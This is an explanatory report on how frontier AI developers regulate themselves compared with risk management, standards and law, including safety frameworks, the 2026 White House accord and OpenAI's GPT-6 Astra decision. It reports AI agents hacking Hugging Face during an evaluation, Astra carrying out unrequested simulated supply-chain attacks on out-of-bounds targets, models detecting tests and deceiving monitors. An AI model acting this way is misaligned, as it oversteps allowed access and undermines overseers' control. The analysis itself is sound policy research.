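# Self-regulation of frontier AI compared with formal risk management and industry standards

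## The three arrangements and the problem of catastrophic risk

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A single model can write software, answer scientific questions and, given the right tools, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near this level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They test their models for dangerous abilities and choose the safeguards, mainly under rules they write themselves. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices have long relied on formal risk management inside the firm and technical standards from outside bodies, both usually backed by a regulator.

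What counts as frontier AI depends partly on how the definition is drafted. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer by computing power, as anyone who trains, or has begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no compute figure, because the frontier moves with the technology and with the tools and permissions that people give a model.

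Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large and possibly irreversible harm to the public. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's RAISE Act has the same definition, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The threshold for harm is fairly low, since one airliner crash can exceed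 it. The World Internet Conference's category of catastrophic and existential risks extends to threats to humanity's long-term survival.

Misuse is one route to such harm. A person with little training in biology might use a model as an expert adviser while making and releasing a pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, through pre-release testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices. The other route is loss of control, in which a model does what nobody asked for. An AI agent working on a long task might use deception to evade its developer's monitoring, escape its restrictions and break into outside computer systems. Governments accepted early that both routes exist. The 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in November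 2023 agreed that catastrophic harm could be "either deliberate or unintentional", as quoted in the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023).

### The three arrangements

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a developer makes without being legally required to. Some are statements of principle. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others helped develop the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, which include the view that prudence at the frontier is common sense. According to the launch notice in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Other commitments are conditional and much more specific. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency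 Preparedness in China* (2025) credits the researcher Holden Karnofsky with their general form, the "if-then commitment", under which safeguards Y must be in place if a model has capability X. Developers gather such commitments in a safety framework, a published policy on how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do when they find them.

Formal risk management is an organisation's set procedure for finding what could go wrong, judging how likely and how bad it would be, and reducing the risk until it is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides the work into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The order matters because the firm sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it has a result it would like to accept. Enterprise risk management applies the procedure to anything that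 could affect the firm's objectives, while safety risk management applies it to the harm a product or plant could do to people.

A standards body is an organisation that writes technical rules by a formal consensus procedure. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), an independent non-governmental body that dates from 1946. ISO produces standards, which the official definition in Electropedia's *standard* (2013) describes as documents "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for common and repeated use. ANSI's *Developing Standards within ISO* explains that the experts on ISO's committees come from the relevant industry, consumer associations, academia, NGOs and government. To reach consensus under the procedures of ISO and IEC, its sister body for electrical technology, these experts must resolve substantial objections. A standards body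 therefore differs from a self-regulatory organisation, through which an industry sets rules for its own members and checks or punishes them.

### Five questions that tell them apart

Companies and officials use the terms "self-regulation" and "standards" loosely, each for very different things. The table therefore compares the arrangements, each in its pure form, on five questions: who writes the rule, what it covers, who checks compliance, who can change it, and what follows a breach. For contrast, it also includes government licensing, in which a firm needs the state's permission before it may act.

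| | Voluntary commitment | Formal risk management | Standards body | Government licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | The developer | The firm, often from published guidelines | A committee of experts, by consensus | The legislature and a regulator |
| What does it cover? | Whatever the developer chooses to name | Risks to the firm's objectives, or harm to people | The standard's subject, for any organisation that adopts it | Every firm that does the licensed activity |
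| Who checks? | The developer, unless it invites outsiders | Managers and internal auditors, sometimes outside auditors | The adopter itself, or separate auditors and certifiers | The regulator, before the activity starts and after |
| Who can change it? | The developer, at will | The firm's management or board | The committee, by a new round of consensus | The legislature or the regulator |
| What follows a breach? | Criticism and lost trust | Internal correction | Loss of a certificate, if there was one | Refusal or loss of the licence, or a fine |

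ISO writes standards, but other bodies assess whether organisations conform to them and issue the certificates. SB 53, one of the newest laws, requires a developer to publish information about a new model no later than the day it deploys the model. No official has to approve the model first, so SB 53 is a disclosure law and does not belong in the licensing column.

In practice the arrangements combine. ISO 31000, whose current edition dates from 2018, is a standard for risk management. ISO (2018) offers it as guidelines for organisations of any size or sector, which can use it to guide an audit but cannot be certified against it. A developer's promise may also cite a standard, and California now requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to describe how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards. Standards and company frameworks can also shape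 the law. FIDH's *ISO*, a guide by a human rights federation, notes that some countries have written ISO standards into their regulations, mainly on health, safety and the environment. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* traces binding rules in the EU, California and New York partly to frameworks that companies first wrote for themselves.

Because of mixtures like these, it is more useful to ask the five questions about a particular rule than to rely on its label. Suppose a developer pledges to follow an ISO standard. Only the committee that wrote the standard can amend it, but the developer can withdraw its pledge at any time. If the developer never hired an auditor, nobody outside will know whether it complied while the pledge was in force.

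### Four features that make catastrophic risk hard to manage

Engineers learned much of what they know about safety from accidents. Investigators study a crash, manufacturers fix the fault, and the next aircraft is safer. This works only if accidents are frequent enough to learn from and small enough for society to absorb, and an AI catastrophe might be neither. Researchers at the World Internet Conference think fraud, disinformation and attacks on critical systems are more pressing today than catastrophe, but the organisation acknowledges that the conditions that could trigger one remain poorly understood. Testing can only partly fill this gap in knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves afterwards, that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and that computer scientists cannot yet provide the reliability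 figures that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet.

The lack of evidence about catastrophic AI risk weakens each arrangement in a different way. A risk manager has to estimate the likelihood of an event with no track record. A standards committee is supposed to work from what Electropedia calls "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience", but there is little to consolidate on catastrophic AI risk. If-then commitments handle the problem best, at least in theory, since Karnofsky argued that people can agree to prepare for a danger without agreeing that it is imminent. But someone must still choose, without data, the level of capability that triggers the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", because early action can entrench measures that do not work and late action can leave the public exposed.

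Near misses are the obvious substitute for accidents, as they are in aviation, but the systems for reporting them are new. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Such incidents include a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk. World Internet Conference researchers assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

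A second difficulty is that the harm would fall mostly on outsiders. The developer collects the revenue from a model, but nearly all of the people who would die in an engineered epidemic are neither its shareholders nor its customers. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an ordinary market failure, in which companies do not bear all the harm their products do to society and so may invest too little in preventing it. Lawsuits might correct this, but it is unclear how far. Victims may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firms that build on it and the people who use it. A firm also cannot pay out more than it owns.

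Developers have reasons to care about strangers, including reputation, the consciences of their staff and fear of harsher laws. But the firm itself judges how much these reasons matter, and under a voluntary commitment or in-house risk management it also decides how much risk strangers should bear. Standards committees give strangers a little more say because consumer groups and NGOs can sit on them, although these groups' influence is limited by the time and expertise they can bring.

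Competition also discourages caution, because a developer that holds a model back for three months of extra tests may lose customers and revenue to one that does not. Bengio and colleagues note that several leading developers have nonetheless adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence so far on how effective these are in the long run. Competitive pressure is strongest on a promise that one company makes alone, and it grows with the cost of keeping that promise. A rule that binds every competitor would remove the disadvantage, which is much of the case for shared standards and for law. But ISO standards are voluntary, so firms that adopt one can still lose business to those that ignore it. A licensing regime applies only within its own jurisdiction, and governments increasingly regard AI as economically and strategically important. They may hesitate to slow their own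 developers if they believe that other countries will not do the same.

The last difficulty is that AI's capabilities already advance faster than people can write rules. In the week of the Dumfries House launch, Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, warned that they could also advance faster than people's ability to control them, as Khaleej Times reported. Bengio and colleagues write that models improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years. As a rough measure of the pace, they report that the programming tasks AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour in the year to February 2026. *Enterprise Engagement and ISO Standards*, from the Enterprise Engagement Alliance, a business group, gives a rough average of three years to produce an ISO standard. If the pace of that one year held for three, the tasks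 would be more than twenty times as long by the time a standard was finished.

Rules become outdated quickly under these conditions. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most AI-specific risk management standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, address narrow AI systems that perform a single kind of task, because committees largely wrote them before frontier models appeared. California's 10²⁶ threshold counts only the computing power used in training, but developers now also improve results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. The legislature seems to have expected such problems, since it told the state's Department of Technology to reassess the definitions every year from 2027.

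A developer can rewrite its own framework in days. That is probably the best practical argument for letting companies write the rules, and also the main reason to distrust the result, because a developer can loosen a threshold just as its newest model approaches it and a competitor is about to launch. SB 53 still lets a large developer change its framework whenever it wants, but tries to expose any loosening by requiring the developer to publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days.

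## What developers have promised

Public debate often confuses joint pledges by several developers, the safety frameworks that individual developers publish, and what developers then do. A joint pledge tends to be short and general because rivals have to agree on every sentence, whereas a company writing its own framework can be far more specific. Neither guarantees how a developer will act. In September 2026, almost three years after publishing its first safety framework, OpenAI joined five other companies in promising the White House stronger internal controls. At the time, the *New York Times* was reporting that staff concerns about security at OpenAI had gone unheeded for months before its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, adds that, according to company emails the newspaper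 saw, executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks.

### Joint pledges before 2026

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made the first major set of joint promises at the White House in July 2023. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) lists eight promises, several of which bear directly on catastrophic risk. The companies promised to have staff and outside experts attack each major new model before its public release, which is called red-teaming. The testers would check whether the model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack computer systems, or copy itself. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from thieves and insiders. They would share information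 about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other, and publish a report on each significant new model. The other promises covered areas such as watermarks for AI-generated images, research on bias, and the use of AI against cancer and climate change.

The red-teaming promise had two large gaps. It applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which exempted GPT-4 and Claude 2, the leading models at the time. And although the companies accepted a general duty to make sure their products were safe before release, they did not specify any test result that would require them to withhold a model. The administration presented all the promises as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

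Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company would choose its own thresholds and publish them in a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

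Safety frameworks, which only a few companies had tried before the Seoul summit, therefore became a commitment that signatories made to each other. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind had followed days before the summit. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

Chinese developers have mostly made their pledges at home. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories at Seoul. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised dedicated safety teams, red-teaming before release, protection of data and infrastructure, and more openness about their models. The list is close to the American one of 2023 and has the same weakness, because the signatories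 did not commit to stopping at any specified level of danger.

### The White House accord of September 2026

In 2026 Donald Trump's administration moved towards closer scrutiny of frontier models, then partly retreated. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before public release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). By September a run of hacking incidents involving AI agents had led several developers to call for a slower pace. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump praised as self-policing.

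The page contains four promises, which the signatories call layers of controls and audits. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes them at length. On 3 December the White House announced dates in a statement for putting them into practice (CNA, 2026).

| What each company promised in September | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process for these controls by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards for them by 31 January 2027 |
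| An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that problems are fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the process and receives the reports | "Aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

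Alignment here means that a model pursues what its developer intends. The controls are also supposed to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.

LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but notes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. For the board review, the companies have promised only to try. The dates are also easier to meet than they look, since a developer could satisfy the deadline by hiring an auditor on 30 December, before the auditor had examined anything.

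The accord leaves most of the detail to the companies. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it creates no legal duty, carries no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and sets no technical standards for what an auditor must test. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomes the accord, asks who would determine whether a company's controls are "robust". This matters because nearly any large software company could claim that its controls are.

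Still, the accord's controls are an important improvement on the 2023 commitments because they are meant to operate during training too, whereas the 2023 red-teaming was tied to public releases. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so a promise about public releases would not have covered them. The promise of a board committee is also new, and it gives somebody other than the chief executive a reason to ask for the audit report.

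The accord contains nothing like the Seoul thresholds. A company could keep all four promises, learn from its auditor that the controls work as designed, and still build a model that most people would consider far too dangerous. Each company still has to decide in its own framework when to stop. The signatories also did not agree to turn their promises into law. They wrote that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps", a much weaker expectation than the White House had expressed in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

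### The Paris call and the Dumfries House Principles

Six weeks later, on 9 November, governments and companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) at a meeting hosted by Emmanuel Macron, the French president. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They accepted the need for continuous internal risk management and for reporting lines that protect their researchers.

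Two parts of the declaration go well beyond the White House accord. The signatories committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so that others could compare models. The value of the first commitment depends on the standards each country has. The commitment on outside testing is weaker, because developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with existing practices. A company that already invites some testers could reasonably conclude that it doesn't need to change anything.

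Sources differ on how many countries and companies signed the Paris call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government lists nine countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. BetaKit reports that the declaration remained open to new endorsements, which may explain the extra countries. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. Only Anthropic and OpenAI joined both the Paris call and the White House accord. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

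The Dumfries House Principles, launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, are even more general. IT-Online reports that they came out of confidential discussions that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, had run since King Charles gathered AI executives in Scotland in September. The ten principles include the view that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Under one, machines must not make decisions to kill or convict.

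It is unclear whether any company signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the principles but that none has formally signed. Signing would make little practical difference, since the principles include no enforcement and no duty to report. Their most concrete passage, on red lines for bioweapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems, leaves those red lines to international agreement. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to secure such an agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

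### How a safety framework works

A safety framework sets out the steps a company follows to get from a broad fear to a decision about a particular model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the example here because it states those steps fairly plainly. The details below come from the April 2025 version. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

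The company first names the risks it will track. OpenAI chose three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It was looking for risks of severe harm, by which it meant an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That threshold is much higher than the one in California's SB 53. The choice of risks matters a great deal because a danger that is not on the list triggers no action. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added harmful manipulation, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

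For each risk, the company then describes a capability threshold. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could create new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Google DeepMind's equivalent is the Critical Capability Level, the point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards.

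Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI planned to run inexpensive automated tests often and to follow them, where needed, with slower and deeper work by experts. A strong result shows that the model can do the task, but a weak result may only mean that the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. Google DeepMind allows for this by setting alert thresholds, which are test results that warn the company before a model reaches the Critical Capability Level.

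Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can take considerable judgment even when the test results are clear. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that it had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Both statements can be true, since a model can give experts substantial help without making a new kind of weapon possible. But a different team could have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

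When a model crosses a threshold, its developer must apply safeguards. Some limit what users can do: the model refuses certain requests, filters block dangerous answers, and only vetted customers get the riskier features. Others protect the weights from theft, because a thief could remove the refusals. OpenAI required safeguards for a High model before release. For a Critical model, it also required them during development, because it reasoned that a model this capable could do severe harm without being released.

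Finally, someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision, and a board committee oversees the process. So the people who approve a launch work for the company that profits from it, though the board committee may have some independence.

Not every framework follows this pattern closely. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around two regular documents, a Frontier Safety Roadmap on planned safety work and a Risk Report on the dangers of its models. It also dropped an earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. xAI's framework of August 2025 was shorter and relied more on simple numerical limits. xAI would accept a system that answered fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous biological and chemical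 queries it was supposed to refuse. For loss of control, it would accept a system that lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will state things it does not believe.

xAI's numbers have a real advantage, in that anyone with the same test could check them. They also show why precision is not enough. A patient attacker can ask the same dangerous question 20 times in different words, and most people would be uneasy about a powerful system that lies 49% of the time.

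### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's framework faced its hardest test yet in the summer of 2026. The company's models had been getting better at hacking quickly. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released that February, was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026).

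OpenAI said its evidence was not good enough to rule out that Astra could break into many well-defended systems by itself. It tightened its controls without yet claiming that Astra had this ability. This is a sensible way to handle weak tests. If a company waits for proof that a model is dangerous, then the worse its tests are, the longer it will go without safeguards. Treating uncertainty as a reason for caution gives the company an incentive to improve its tests, at least for as long as it is willing to accept the burden of tighter controls.

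On 1 September OpenAI dropped its earlier qualification and classified Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. The framework allows a company to release a dangerous model if safeguards reduce the risk enough, and OpenAI kept its launch plans because it judged that restricting Astra's most dangerous features would do this. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

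The rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), promised access within days to paying ChatGPT users and businesses that build on its models. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI plans to widen access and relax some of the cyber restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

The argument for the decision is that defenders also need strong tools, and that most of Astra's users have no interest in hacking anyone. Customers who want help with a spreadsheet lose nothing when the model refuses to write an exploit. The argument against it is that the restrictions may not hold. A filter gives little protection if clever users can get around it, and its failure does more damage when the model is more capable.

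Outside evidence came late and only partly answers the question. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In a full simulation, the model completed a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder reaches victims through software they trust, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked the model to carry out the attack, and the targets were out of bounds. The Next Web (2026) reported these figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

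Because the filters were off, the test cannot show how often the released product would do such a thing, but it does suggest that the filters have a lot to block. The launch restrictions, such as refusing requests for help with hacking, most obviously address misuse. In the test, however, the model carried out the simulated attacks without being asked to, which is closer to loss of control.

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, then judged that Astra met it, chose the restrictions and approved the launch. Nothing known about the decision shows bad faith, and the company publicly gave Astra its most alarming label at some commercial risk. But readers have to rely largely on OpenAI's word that the remaining danger was acceptable.

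### What companies' own rules offer

In the Astra case, OpenAI went from its first public warning to a restricted launch in 27 days, which shows how quickly a company can act under its own rules. Joint pledges take longer, but the White House accord's signatories still agreed dates for its main controls within about nine weeks of signing it. The Cato Institute values this flexibility and approves of letting companies choose their own auditors without a government licensing system, which it expects would have the usual faults of such systems.

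Company rules can also be more specific about frontier models than general rules usually are. The accord lists cybersecurity as a concern in a single word, while OpenAI's framework describes what kind of attack a model would have to carry out, against what kind of target and with how much human help, before the strictest safeguards apply. That description can be wrong, but it is specific enough for engineers to design a test and for critics to dispute the threshold.

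Much of this detail depends on knowledge that only developers have. They can test a model months before anyone else sees it, watch its abilities grow during training, and see what users try to do with it afterwards. National Law Review notes, in favour of the accord's approach, that companies have technical knowledge that regulators may lack. Trump argued this more bluntly, telling reporters that it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into models this complex.

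He is right about the difficulty. In early August 2026, an official who wanted to know how dangerous Astra was would have had to ask OpenAI, which makes OpenAI a natural choice to write the rule. But for the same reason, the official would have struggled to tell whether OpenAI was following it.

The benefits are also limited to the companies that take part. The Cato Institute notes that a new developer that never signed the accord has promised nothing under it, and that smaller companies had no say in a standard that courts might later treat as normal industry practice. A careful framework at OpenAI does little to protect the public from an equally capable model built by a company without one.

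## Whether a developer can be held to its own promise

Even a developer with a careful framework may abandon it when it becomes expensive. Sceptics of self-regulation argue that keeping a safety promise can slow a developer down and reduce its revenue while its rivals gain from the delay, and that the developer can rewrite the promise without anyone else's consent. They conclude that promises will tend to weaken when keeping them starts to hurt the developer, which is often also when the public most needs them.

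The argument applies even to sincere promises. An executive may promise to pause, then find two years later that a pause would let a company she trusts less take over the market. She could persuade herself, perhaps correctly, that loosening the promise is the responsible choice.

### A game with two developers

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the argument precise. Suppose two developers have each promised to pause if their next model turns out to be dangerous, and both models do. Each developer must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to pause or race ahead. The numbers below show how good each result is for each developer, in arbitrary units.

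| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

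Now suppose that a developer expects a penalty of *p* for breaking its promise. Racing is worth 4 − *p* if the rival pauses and 1 − *p* if the rival races, while pausing is still worth 3 and 0. Pausing is therefore better in both cases if *p* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, racing is worth 2.5 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and −0.5 instead of 0 if the rival races.

A developer's incentive to keep a promise depends on the expected penalty for breaking it, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If outsiders catch only one broken promise in four, the penalty has to be four times as large to have the same effect as if they caught every one. The penalty could be a legal fine, a sanction from an industry body, or the loss of staff and customers, but none of these works well if nobody can see what the developer did.

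Repeated rounds can also give both developers a reason to keep their promises. Suppose each pauses for as long as the other does, but races forever once the other has cheated. A developer that cheats gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round, so it has no reason to cheat if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. This works only if each developer can see whether the other paused, and it fails if either thinks that winning the current round would give it a permanent lead.

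The numbers are assumptions. A developer that thought racing might lead to its own destruction would give racing a much lower score, and the table leaves out the public. Judging whether real developers face these payoffs requires looking at the evidence for each premise.

### Testing the premises

Some safety promises are much harder to keep than others. In the post announcing its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had applied its ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. These safeguards are aimed mainly at people with fairly modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. The next levels looked far harder. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

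Keeping a promise can also make the product worse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that limiting a model's abilities can hinder commercial objectives, because the coding skill that customers pay for is also useful for hacking. But Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that a reputation for safety can attract customers, business partners and talented staff. If those benefits are large enough, a company will keep its promise even if there is no penalty for breaking it.

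The evidence that rivals gain when a developer pauses is thin. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company weakened its promise because it expected the situation to arise. How much a rival would gain depends on how long the pause lasts and how far behind the rival is.

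The third premise is the hardest to dispute. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to guard the company's public mission. Nobody else has to agree, and the public may learn of a change only on the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

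A developer can often avoid acting on its promise without rewriting it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined 12 frameworks and found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can do so and then continue training without breaking its promise.

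### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, seemed firmer than this. Its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed the pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, in force from 24 February 2026, but kept the safeguards it already had in place.

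Anthropic gave several reasons besides competition. One was that its tests were less decisive than it had hoped. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies were ambiguous too, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had expected that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other developers to act. Ambiguous results made a weak argument for action, and the political climate had turned against regulation anyway.

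The old policy may also have given Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report this argument in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The problem is general to promises that a company enforces on itself, since stricter consequences give the company more to gain from interpreting its own tests favourably.

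People disagree about how firm the pledge ever was. Holden Karnofsky, the researcher who wrote about if-then commitments, led the rewrite. He wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but he accepted that readers could easily have got a different impression. Williams and Freund found the warning in a footnote and fault Anthropic for not correcting people who thought the pledge was binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

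Karnofsky makes a good argument about the pledge's wording. But if Anthropic was free to drop the pledge whenever rivals failed to match it, the sceptics' third premise was true of the strictest promise in the industry.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations involving a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies only if it can replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI research by machines has roughly doubled the pace of progress. First, if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead of everyone else, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes its lead is significant. Second, if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. In any other situation, it "would strongly consider" a pause.

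The commitment to match competitors is a clever response to the game because Anthropic never has to pause while a rival races, so it never ends up with 0. But when the rival pauses, Anthropic could still get 4 by racing, and only its own promise prevents this. The company also admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The rewrite removed both the threshold and the obligation, and kept only a much higher threshold for automated research. Anthropic was still willing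 to explain itself, and published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but the rewrite freed it from a duty that was close to applying.

### Clauses about rivals

Many developers' promises depend on what their competitors do. Williams and colleagues counted 13 organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 and found that at least six, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, explicitly or implicitly measured marginal risk, the danger a model adds when other companies' similar models already exist.

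*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

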